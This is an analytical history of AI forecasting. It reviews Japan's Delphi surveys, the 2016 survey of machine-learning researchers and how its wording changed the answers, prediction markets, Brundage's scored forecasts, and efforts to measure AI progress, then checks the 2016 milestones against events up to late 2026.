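The Japanese government draws up a Science and Technology Basic Plan every five years under a 1995 law. NISTEP carried out its tenth forecasting survey to provide evidence for the 2016 to 2020 plan (Yokoo and Ogasawara, 2014, *第10回科学技術予測調査*). In *ST Foresight 2019*, the institute described the next survey as basic information for science policy and the following Basic Plan. Unlike the White House, Japan therefore had a regular process for supplying forecasts to policymakers.

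Tracing any one AI date from the survey to a decision is much harder. Officials may have found the survey's other answers more useful. Information technology supplied 24 of the 100 topics that experts rated most important and 21 of the 100 they rated most uncertain. It supplied only 4 of the 100 in which they thought Japan was most competitive, and 3 of those concerned high-performance computing. A ministry could learn that experts considered Japan relatively weak in an important field, whether or not it believed the forecast of a learning robot by 2030.

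The experts also said which government measure would do most to make each topic technically possible. For 566 of the 932 topics, they most often chose resources, ahead of staff, cooperation and better conditions for research. This preference was to be expected, since nearly four-fifths of the responses came from people working in research and development, who stood to benefit from more resources.

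### How many of Japan's predictions came true

NISTEP has a record of old predictions that people have gone back to check, which very few AI forecasters had in 2015. Yokoo and Koshiba report that about two-thirds of the topics in the first five surveys at least partly came true. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, gives separate figures for topics that fully came true and those that partly did, about 20 years after each survey.

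| Survey | Year checked | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell by almost two-thirds from the first survey to the fifth. Experts may have become worse at forecasting, but the questions also changed. The share of topics they expected to be realised in the short term fell from about 24% to under 2% over the same span. Later surveys also included more topics about technologies coming into wide use, which depends on social conditions as well as engineering. Graders often marked these topics as partly realised.

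The same institute has since checked whether 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys had been realised (*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*, 2023). Staff searched press releases and news articles, sent experts questionnaires about the unclear cases, and took the results to specialists for a final decision. The specialists judged about 70% of the topics fully or partly realised.

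A topic could count as "partly realised" if some of what it described had happened, or if its definition was unclear but it had come true to some extent. One topic, for example, was that better methods of checking software would let people develop large, error-free programs quickly. Two fair-minded graders could easily disagree about how to grade that.

These success rates also do not measure how accurate the predicted dates were, because the graders asked only whether something had happened by the time they checked. A technology that experts predicted within 8 years but that took 19 would still count as realised after 20. Mullins's team had also checked whether events happened near the predicted time, which is a harder test, so the Japanese record does not contradict the White House's comparison with coin flips. It does suggest that expert panels are fairly good at identifying technologies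 that will eventually exist in some form.

### AI's disappearance from the Japanese survey

A country can stop asking about AI even if it has a regular forecasting system. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all of Japan's Delphi surveys for topics containing "AI" or the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. They found 122 such topics, none from before 1987.

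| Survey year | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The numbers lag behind booms in AI because committees choose the topics some years before NISTEP publishes the results. The 1987 and 1992 surveys included a workstation that would do a secretary's job. The 1997, 2001 and 2005 surveys included an "AI chip" that could understand emotions, and its importance score fell from 64 to 59 to 49 out of 100. The 2019 survey included a society in which AI had spread so far that 30% of working-age people did not work. By 2025 experts were considering general AI that surpasses specialists, and how to respond if AI overtakes people.

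Kishimoto and Tomizawa's search missed some relevant topics. The six topics they found for 2015 do not include the brain-like system or the learning robot, because neither description contains their search terms. The 2005 and 2010 surveys may have included similar topics under other names.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa compared the topics' importance scores, not their predicted dates, so their results show how much attention AI received but not whether experts thought it was getting closer. Comparing the dates would also take care, because the committees changed some of the repeated topics. Between the sixth and seventh surveys, for instance, they gave some a more ambitious goal or moved them to a later stage of development, so experts might have predicted a later year only because the topic had become harder to achieve.

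How NISTEP chose topics may have contributed to the gap. Its surveys had shifted towards technologies that could solve known social problems, and in 2010 it organised the topics across disciplines instead of by technical field. It later warned that people who work backwards from known problems may fail to imagine what a new technology could make possible. In 2014 it went back to organising topics by technical field and gave AI its own subfield.

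AI did not become the experts' main concern as the number of AI topics grew. The science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai (2026) reports that in the twelfth survey, whose final report came out in March 2026, the five topics with the highest importance scores were about recycling in battery manufacturing, urban flooding, river embankments, weather forecasting and protecting control systems from intruders.

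Officials preparing the Basic Plan for 2011 to 2015 had a new national survey from 2010, but none of its 832 topics mentioned AI by name. AlexNet helped start the deep-learning boom only two years after the survey.

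## The 2016 expert survey and the first projects to measure AI progress

In June 2016, while the White House was collecting public comments on AI, Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans were finishing a survey of machine-learning researchers. They received 352 replies and published their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, in May 2017. The National Science and Technology Council could not use the survey in October 2016 and relied on Müller and Bostrom's older, smaller one.

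### How the survey worked

The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. About 21% responded. The invitation offered a payment and did not mention the subject, so people with strong views about advanced AI had no special reason to accept.

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it. This is a much harder test than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered most professions rather than every task.

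Each respondent received a random selection of questions. Most got a direct question about HLMI. A smaller group first estimated when machines could do four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Finally, they forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

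The team also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years within which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, although a typing error changed 50 years to 40 for HLMI.

To combine these answers, the team turned each person's three points into a full timeline:

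1. They took a gamma curve, which starts at 0% in the present and climbs towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set its shape and how far it stretches into the future.
2. For each person, they chose the two numbers that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.
3. For each future year *t*, they averaged the heights of all the curves: group probability = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] ÷ *n*.
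4. The group's 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

This kind of average can differ a lot from the typical answer. If one person in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the rest are certain that it won't, the average probability is 10% but the median is 0%. A gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so the method treats someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive as someone who expects it very late.

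The survey somewhat under-represents senior researchers. A sample of non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents, though the paper describes the demographic differences between the two groups as small. The under-representation probably did little harm, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates that respondents gave.

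### The main results

The averaged curves gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). For full automation of labour, the same probabilities were reached at 20 and 122 years, and the paper's abstract rounds the 122 to 120.

These two results contradict each other. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so HLMI cannot arrive before full automation is possible. Yet respondents put HLMI 77 years earlier. Respondents were assigned one question or the other at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one group being more optimistic.

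Forecasts also depended heavily on where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia put the 50% date for HLMI 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. If each government had consulted only researchers educated in its own country, Chinese officials would have heard a 50% date of 2044 and American officials one of 2092.

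The two groups gave almost the same forecast for truck driving, which they expected machines to manage in a little over ten years. For retail sales, one group expected this in 10 years and the other in 20. The groups disagreed much less about some near-term applications than about the distant future. The paper does not explain why. Many of the respondents who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by then.

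Grace's team compared its result with the computer scientist Toby Walsh's survey of AI and robotics experts, reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). The median 50% dates were 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the robotics experts. The machine-learning researchers' median on the most similar question was 2057. Grace's team took the similar dates as a sign that its result would hold outside machine learning.

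However, Walsh had used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, so his respondents should have given earlier dates, but they gave slightly later ones. The similar dates may mean that people pay little attention to the exact definition. Non-experts in Walsh's survey gave a median of 2039, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

Two other results affect how much to trust the dates. A third of the respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive. More than half of those who answered a question about disagreement guessed that they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher, even though the forecasts varied greatly. A planner who asked one or two prominent researchers for the field's view could easily have received personal opinions that the researchers mistook for the consensus.

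Some questions were about safety. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). About 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Respondents also read an extract from Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

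### What happened when the question changed

Asking different versions of the questions let the team measure how much the wording affected the answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers before any curve-fitting.

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
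| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Full automation of labour | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (within 40 years) |

In the bottom row, people asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. People asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years said 30%. Both groups were answering the same question, but their answers differed by 20 percentage points.

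Respondents who were asked for probabilities also gave later forecasts for when jobs could be automated. For truck drivers, both groups gave a 50% chance after ten years, and their forecasts differed only for later dates. For surgeons, the group asked for probabilities reached 50% after 50 years, compared with 30 years for the other group. The gap was widest for AI researchers. The group asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance that this job would be automatable within 50 years, while the other group gave a 50% chance.

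Forecasts for narrower tasks also depended on how the question was asked. The median respondent asked for a year gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay within seven years, but those asked for a probability gave it only a 25% chance within ten.

Psychologists had seen differences like these before but had not clearly established which version is more accurate. Grace's team therefore averaged the two. This was reasonable, but the resulting figure of 45 years lies between two sets of answers that disagree.

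Asking about jobs first made an even bigger difference. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. This may be because respondents in the jobs group had just named a job they expected to be especially hard to automate, and still had it in mind when they considered all jobs. People who were asked directly about HLMI may have pictured progress in general.

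The figure of 122 years also depends partly on the curves fitted to the answers. Half of the people in the jobs group gave no forecast beyond 50 years, and at 50 years their median answer was 3%. For most of them, the curve alone determined when the chance would reach 50%. A different family of curves could have fitted the same answers and given quite a different date.

If a funder in 2017 had applied Karnofsky's test of at least a 10% chance within 20 years, using HLMI as a stand-in for transformative AI, the result would have depended on which survey question they used and how they combined the answers. Both versions of the direct question pass the test. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance at exactly 10%, and a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates from those who gave dates implies about 18%. On the jobs question, one group gave 0.01% and the other gave a 10% date 50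 years away, so both versions fail. But the averaged curves for the jobs question reach 10% at 20 years, which just passes, presumably because a minority of respondents expected full automation much earlier than the rest.

The funder's decision would therefore have depended on choices about wording and averaging that most readers never saw. It would have been safer to check whether a plan made sense under both 50% dates, 2056 and 2106, that resulted from the two main wordings when respondents named a year.

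The paper's timeline chart can also mislead because it mixes answers from different sets of questions. In the combined forecasts, machines would routinely prove publishable mathematical theorems in about 43 years and do an AI researcher's job in 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. AI Impacts warns against concluding from this gap that AI research is much harder than mathematics, because proving theorems was a narrow task and AI researcher was a whole occupation. A question about the job of a mathematician might have produced a much later date.

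### Who used the survey

The paper begins with the argument that governments need better forecasts to adapt public policy, but it appeared after several of the decisions it might have informed. Karnofsky published his forecast in May 2016, while researchers were still filling in the questionnaire. Both White House reports came out before the paper, and China's plan came out less than two months after it.

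The Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the work. Open Philanthropy was Karnofsky's organisation, and its support helped to fill the gap he had complained about.

Other forecasters were among the clearest users of the 2016 survey. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which reports a later expert survey, calls it "widely discussed". Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describes a survey from late 2019 whose answers were compared with those from 2016. The 2016 survey also came up in the debate about how dangerous AI is. AI Impacts' page lists 41 links from other posts and websites, including two discussions of Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI threatens human survival. Most of the others are news stories and blog posts, several about ways the world might end. These links show what bloggers and journalists noticed,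 but they would not include a briefing inside a ministry or a laboratory.

The abstract gives the 50% estimates of 45 and 120 years but leaves out the figure that mattered most for a planner like Karnofsky, the 10% chance of HLMI within nine years. An official who read only the abstract would have been reassured.

### Betting on technology at SciCast and Metaculus

Forecasters would have to wait decades to check a prediction about 2061, but some had already turned to questions they could settle within months. In January 2014, George Mason University launched SciCast, a prediction market for science and technology, with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. George Mason University's *scicast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) reports that Jason Matheny, the programme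 manager, hoped SciCast would help governments and companies understand technological trends.

Participants bet points on the answers to questions, so people who had forecast well gained more influence over the result. In *Question Authority*, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum invited its readers to bet on subjects including robotics, drones and smart cars. SciCast eventually had more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions. IARPA reports that SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. That figure covers science and technology as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts of AI.

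SciCast also let forecasters link questions. For example, a participant could connect a question about Amazon's plan to deliver packages by drone to a new question about aviation rules. Suppose forecasters think regulators have a 40% chance of approving such flights, and that deliveries have a 50% chance of starting if the flights are approved and a 5% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of deliveries starting is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. If news then raises the chance of approval to 80%, the forecast for deliveries automatically rises to 41%.

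This could have helped with the White House's milestones, since officials wanted to know what progress on transfer learning, for example, would imply about general AI. But participants would have had to wait decades to find out whether their forecasts about general AI were right. SciCast lost its main IARPA funding and was on hiatus by January 2016, nine months before the National Science and Technology Council suggested forecasting tournaments as a way to track AI.

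Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities without a market, began posting AI questions at about the same time. One of the first, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), was about Go. It opened on 22 December 2015, and 131 people took part. The community put the chance at 90%, and the answer was yes by mid-March 2016, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.01.

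The result is less impressive than the score suggests, because forecasters could change their answers until 1 March, and DeepMind had announced in January that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui. The question does show that a crowd can update its forecasts quickly when news arrives, which is useful for planning the next few months but not for planning for 2040.

### Brundage's graded forecasts

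Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and a colleague of some of the survey's authors, made short-term forecasts by himself and graded them in public. In early 2016 he plotted the best scores that a single learning method had achieved across several dozen Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional game tester's score. He extended the trend in the median score both linearly and exponentially, and in May he forecast a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. Two new DeepMind results were within that range, one near the bottom and one near the top.

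In January 2017 Brundage published a longer list of forecasts, with a probability for each. A year later, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he graded them with help from specialists.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
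| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Superhuman play at the game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Superhuman play in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| An impressive advance in transfer learning | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
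| A deep-learning program in the top three of a StarCraft contest | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Atari learning with 5% of the data a 2016 system needed | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. His sum has twelve terms, but the table has only eleven forecasts, which average 0.21. The extra term appears to be a secondary forecast about transfer learning that he had said he would leave out.

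All four mistaken forecasts overestimated progress. Brundage thought he had trusted a few optimistic experts too much, and had taken the popularity of transfer learning as a sign that a breakthrough was near when it was partly a sign that the problem was hard. His extrapolations, the first three forecasts in the table, did much better. They average 0.12, while the other eight forecasts average about 0.25. The sample is small, and two of the three extrapolations concern the same score, but the result agrees with Mullins's finding that forecasts based on trends are more accurate than those based on opinion.

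Marc Bellemare, a specialist who helped with the grading, raised the more serious objection that all three extrapolations would have failed if they had compared systems with equal computing power. The winning median score of 434% came from Ape-X, which used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best score Brundage knew of with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%. Counting those three extrapolations as failures raises the average for the eleven forecasts to 0.30, worse than always saying 50%. Brundage had correctly forecast what laboratories would achieve, but partly because they used more computing power, a trend that OpenAI charted a few months later in *AI and Compute*.

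Even a perfect record of Atari forecasts would have been little guide to AI in 2040. Each game limits playing time, so scores must level off somewhere, and a median of 434% does not indicate when a machine could run a shop. Brundage chose short forecasts because he wanted feedback quickly and expected them to be more reliable. Making these forecasts left him less confident in his own judgement and more sceptical of other people's forecasts.

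In his January 2017 post, Brundage called the literature on AI forecasting "pretty sparse". For predictions of how quickly businesses would adopt AI, he pointed to consultancies such as Forrester Research, but he could not afford their $500 reports, so he could not tell how they reached their figures.

### The EFF's progress measurements

Anyone who wanted to extrapolate trends first had to find the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, began collecting it in 2017 with support from Open Philanthropy. EFF staff wanted to know which kinds of AI they should start addressing through law and politics, so they could anticipate problems.

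*Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) organised its data in three levels. The top level consisted of problems, such as understanding written language. Each problem had one or more metrics, usually standard tests, and each metric had a series of dated scores from published papers. Where possible, the charts compared these scores with human performance. Eckersley and Nasser took some of the data from earlier collections, including ones by Grace and Brundage, and invited anyone to add more.

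In one set of results, programs had solved a test of simple reading-comprehension questions when they could train on 10,000 examples of each type of question, but not when they had only 1,000. This was more useful to a planner than a headline about machines learning to read, because it showed that the systems still needed a large number of examples.

The collection worked best for problems that researchers already knew how to measure. Eckersley and Nasser also listed problems that had no metric, including several on safety, such as how to build general AI agents that behave as expected. To test generality, they proposed requiring a single system to solve every other solved problem in the collection. This test is similar to the White House's milestone of one method replacing many, and nobody had a series of scores from which to extrapolate progress towards it.

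It was also hard to tell which charts would matter. One tracked how well programs could predict the next piece of a text, alongside estimates of human ability that went back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951. Companies later built large language models by training them on this task, but in 2017 the chart was one of dozens. EFF stopped updating the collection after that year, so trend forecasters had old data in a field where scores could change within months.

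### The first AI Index

Stanford's AI Index also appeared in 2017 and had a broader scope. In Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham said people were "flying blind" in discussions about AI because they lacked data. The first edition had at least 18 measures.

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) divides its measures into two main groups. Measures of activity include conference attendance and investment in start-ups, and measures of performance include how well computers understand images and prove theorems. The report also combines trends from universities and industry into an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index", meant to show how lively the field was.

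The report lists areas where AI had made significant progress towards human performance or surpassed it, and discusses why such comparisons are difficult. For instance, a program can outscore people on a particular speech-recognition test but still perform poorly in a noisy room, which is why Brundage marked his speech forecast as wrong.

Universities and ministries could use the activity measures immediately, since rising course enrolments are a reason to hire teachers whether or not HLMI is near. But the measures were a poor guide to when HLMI would arrive, because investment rises not only when technology improves but also when investors become overexcited, as they did over expert systems in the 1980s. The report included comments from a range of AI experts to help interpret the data, so its readers were again relying on expert opinion about the long run.

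## How the forecasts compare with events up to 2026

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is the easiest long-range forecast to check, because it asked about 32 narrow tasks as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The tasks ranged from folding laundry to proving theorems, and each was put to a random group of at least 24 researchers. Their forecasts gave most of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years, by June 2026.

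The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if none chose to. This definition let respondents ignore research fashions and budgets, but it makes their forecasts hard to grade. Although a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, a task may lack one only because nobody has tried to build the system.

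### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Levermore (2023) graded the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because the survey's definition gives a laboratory a year to build its system, he compared what AI could do by then with what the experts had expected after five and a half years. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The experts' median answers implied about 9.

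AI had done better than expected at generating text and writing code, and worse than expected at games and robotics. It had succeeded at ten tasks, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering three kinds of factual question and playing poker at championship level.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. Levermore needed a probability for each task at five and a half years to calculate this, but the survey had only the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. When five and a half years fell between two of these, he used the lower probability. For simple Python code, the 10% date was 3 years away and the 50% date was 10 years away, so he used 10%, whereas a straight line between them gives 24%. He also rounded anything below 10% up to 10%.

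The rounding rule makes the experts look more cautious than they were. The rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 expected successes instead of about 9. Levermore thought the rounding unfairly penalised the experts, and it did on the Python task, which AI could do, where it raises the squared error from 0.57 to 0.81. But it helps them on tasks that AI had not yet mastered. For example, the straight-line method gives a 35% chance that AI could translate as well as an untrained bilingual person, and rounding that down to 10% cuts the squared error from 0.12 to 0.01. The two effects nearly cancel over all 32 tasks, and the straight-line method gives a score of 0.22.

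Levermore also tested whether different dates would have scored better. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. He took this as mild evidence that the experts had judged the overall speed of progress correctly. Applying his stated rounding rule to the published dates makes the gaps smaller, with scores of 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones.

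The experts were less accurate at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would also have scored about 0.22.

### Alexander's different verdict on school essays

The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He counted eleven successes, Levermore's ten plus writing a high-school history essay. The survey required an essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore did not think AI had reached that standard by February 2023, but Alexander thought it had done so that year, the year by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance.

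Alexander compared each task's arrival with its 50% date and found that six tasks had come early and six had come late or were overdue. Only one task, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, had missed its 90% date. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

The two methods can treat the same success very differently. If Levermore had accepted the essay, his score for the experts would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24, because his rule gave the task only a 10% chance of success within five and a half years. Another version of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives a score of 0.19, and a different verdict on one such task would be enough to explain the difference. With so few tasks, a score near 0.21 shows little more than that the experts did somewhat better than they would have by always saying 50%.

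### Mathematics came decades early

The largest errors were in mathematics. The median 50% date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, was about 2051. For AI that could "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, it was about 2066. The 10% dates were about 2031 for the Putnam and 2026 for the theorems.

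Different people answered the two questions, which may explain why the harder task has the earlier 10% date. Only 31 researchers considered the question about theorems, and about half of them had to name years, so the date of 2066 comes from roughly 15 people.

AI reached the level of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students, in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A system that strong should have little trouble with the Putnam, so the milestone arrived about 25 years before the date by which forecasters gave it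 a 50% chance, and at least five years before the date by which they gave it a 10% chance.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as an example of an insight whose timing nobody can predict.

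Whether AI has met the milestone on theorems depends on its exact wording. The survey required AI to work autonomously and to think up the theorems as well as prove them. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so Claude did not think it up, and Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

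A forecaster had a similar difficulty that summer. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* set out to mark the prediction as wrong, but found the case "more ambiguous" than expected. The Riemann proof shows that AI can produce mathematics of that quality, but not how much it can do without a mathematician choosing the problem and guiding the work.

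One event happening by its 10% date is not strong evidence against a group of forecasters, since this should happen one time in ten. The Putnam result adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same general progress in AI reasoning probably produced both results. But the size of the error matters to anyone who planned around the 50% dates. A university that in 2016 relied on the 50% date of 2066 would have expected today's doctoral students in mathematics to retire before AI could do their work.

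Experts still disagreed widely about AI's prospects in mathematics shortly before the proof. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If a proof with human guidance counts, AI solved one about 14 years before that deadline, and the squared error is 0.04 for the 81% forecast and 0.49 for the 30% forecast.

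### The other milestones after ten years

In Levermore's table, 28 of the 32 tasks had a 50% date no later than mid-2026. The four exceptions were the two mathematics tasks, writing a bestselling story, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* counts only 20 tasks within ten years because it combines the answers of respondents who gave dates, used in the table, with those of respondents who gave probabilities. For example, the first group's 50% date for a song good enough for the US Top 40 was ten years away, but the second group gave only a 27.5% chance within ten years.

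The experts gave each task only an even chance of being feasible by its 50% date. Linear interpolation between the median dates implies that about 18 of the 32 tasks should have been feasible by June 2026. Alexander's eleven successes and the Putnam bring the actual count to 12, or 13 if a judge accepts the theorems. Another six tasks involve only language, sound or pictures: everyday translation, telephone banking, reading aloud like an actor, recognising an object from one picture, and writing two kinds of pop song. If AI can now do all six to the survey's standard, the total including the theorems is 19, close to what the experts expected.

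The table lists the clearest cases and the main disputed ones. Its dates are the median answers from people who were asked to name years.

| Task | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Status in late 2026 | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2017, 2019, 2021 | Met in 2019 | Alexander |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2021, 2026, 2036 | Met in 2022 | Alexander |
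| Write simple Python programs | 2019, 2026, 2036 | Met in 2021, though disputable | Alexander |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2018, 2023, 2031 | Met in 2023; not yet met that February, in Levermore's view | Alexander; Levermore |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2031, 2051, 2071 | Met, judging by harder results | QbitAI |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2026, 2066, 2106 | Quality reached in 2026; autonomy disputed | Lean and Mathlib communities; Planned Obsolescence |
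| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2018, 2020, 2022 | Not shown by 2023; feasibility disputable | Levermore; Alexander |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2018, 2021, 2026 | Not met by 2023; uncertain since | Levermore; Alexander |

Whether language models have achieved the Python task is disputable because the survey specified a system given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models were trained on a great deal of code, probably including the programs they are asked to write. A planner who wanted to know when AI would write useful code could ignore this objection, but it matters more to someone using the milestone to measure how well machines learn from a few examples.

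The experts gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2026, so about eight of them should have been feasible by then. In 2023, Levermore and Alexander both counted only four of the nine as feasible. The other five were telephone banking, folding laundry and three game-playing tasks: StarCraft 2, Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

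Whether the experts' forecasts about games were right depends on what "feasible" means. They were right if a leading laboratory could train a champion Angry Birds player in less than a year, even if none ever does, but overconfident if only demonstrations count. Levermore counted only public demonstrations and admitted that this probably made his total too low.

### Folding laundry and other physical tasks

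The median respondent in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry about 44 years before they could prove publishable theorems. AI has since contributed to new mathematical proofs, but it is uncertain whether any robot can fold clothes "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", as the survey required. A robot that folds towels slowly, or only on a prepared table, would not meet that standard.

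In 2023 Levermore judged that AI had not yet met any of the survey's three robotics tasks, which were folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Researchers who answered a new version of the survey later that year still gave AI at least a 50% chance of folding laundry within ten years, but less than a 50% chance of wiring a new house in that time.

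More recent forecasts suggest that general-purpose household robots are still some years off. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot. It also cites an expert panel from 2020 and 2021, which expected that within ten years machines would be able to take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. Neither forecast is specifically about laundry, and a machine could learn to fold shirts long before it could do housework in general.

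A planner in 2016 who relied on the experts' ordering would have expected robots in shops and laundries long before AI in research departments. Frey and Osborne's job forecasts had a similar weakness, because they ranked mathematicians among the workers safest from automation.

### Knowledge or a habitual distance

The 2016 experts may have predicted roughly the right number of successes for a poor reason. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and count from the present. "Six years" sounds right for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, whether the question is asked in 2016 or 2022. If the task is then solved in 2023, the forecast made in 2016 is off by only one year, while the same answer given in 2022 is off by five.

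The 2016 respondents seem to have favoured round numbers. Of the 32 median dates for a 50% chance of success, 15 were exactly ten years away, including those for running a race, composing a Top 40 song and writing Python. Respondents to Japan's surveys had done much the same.

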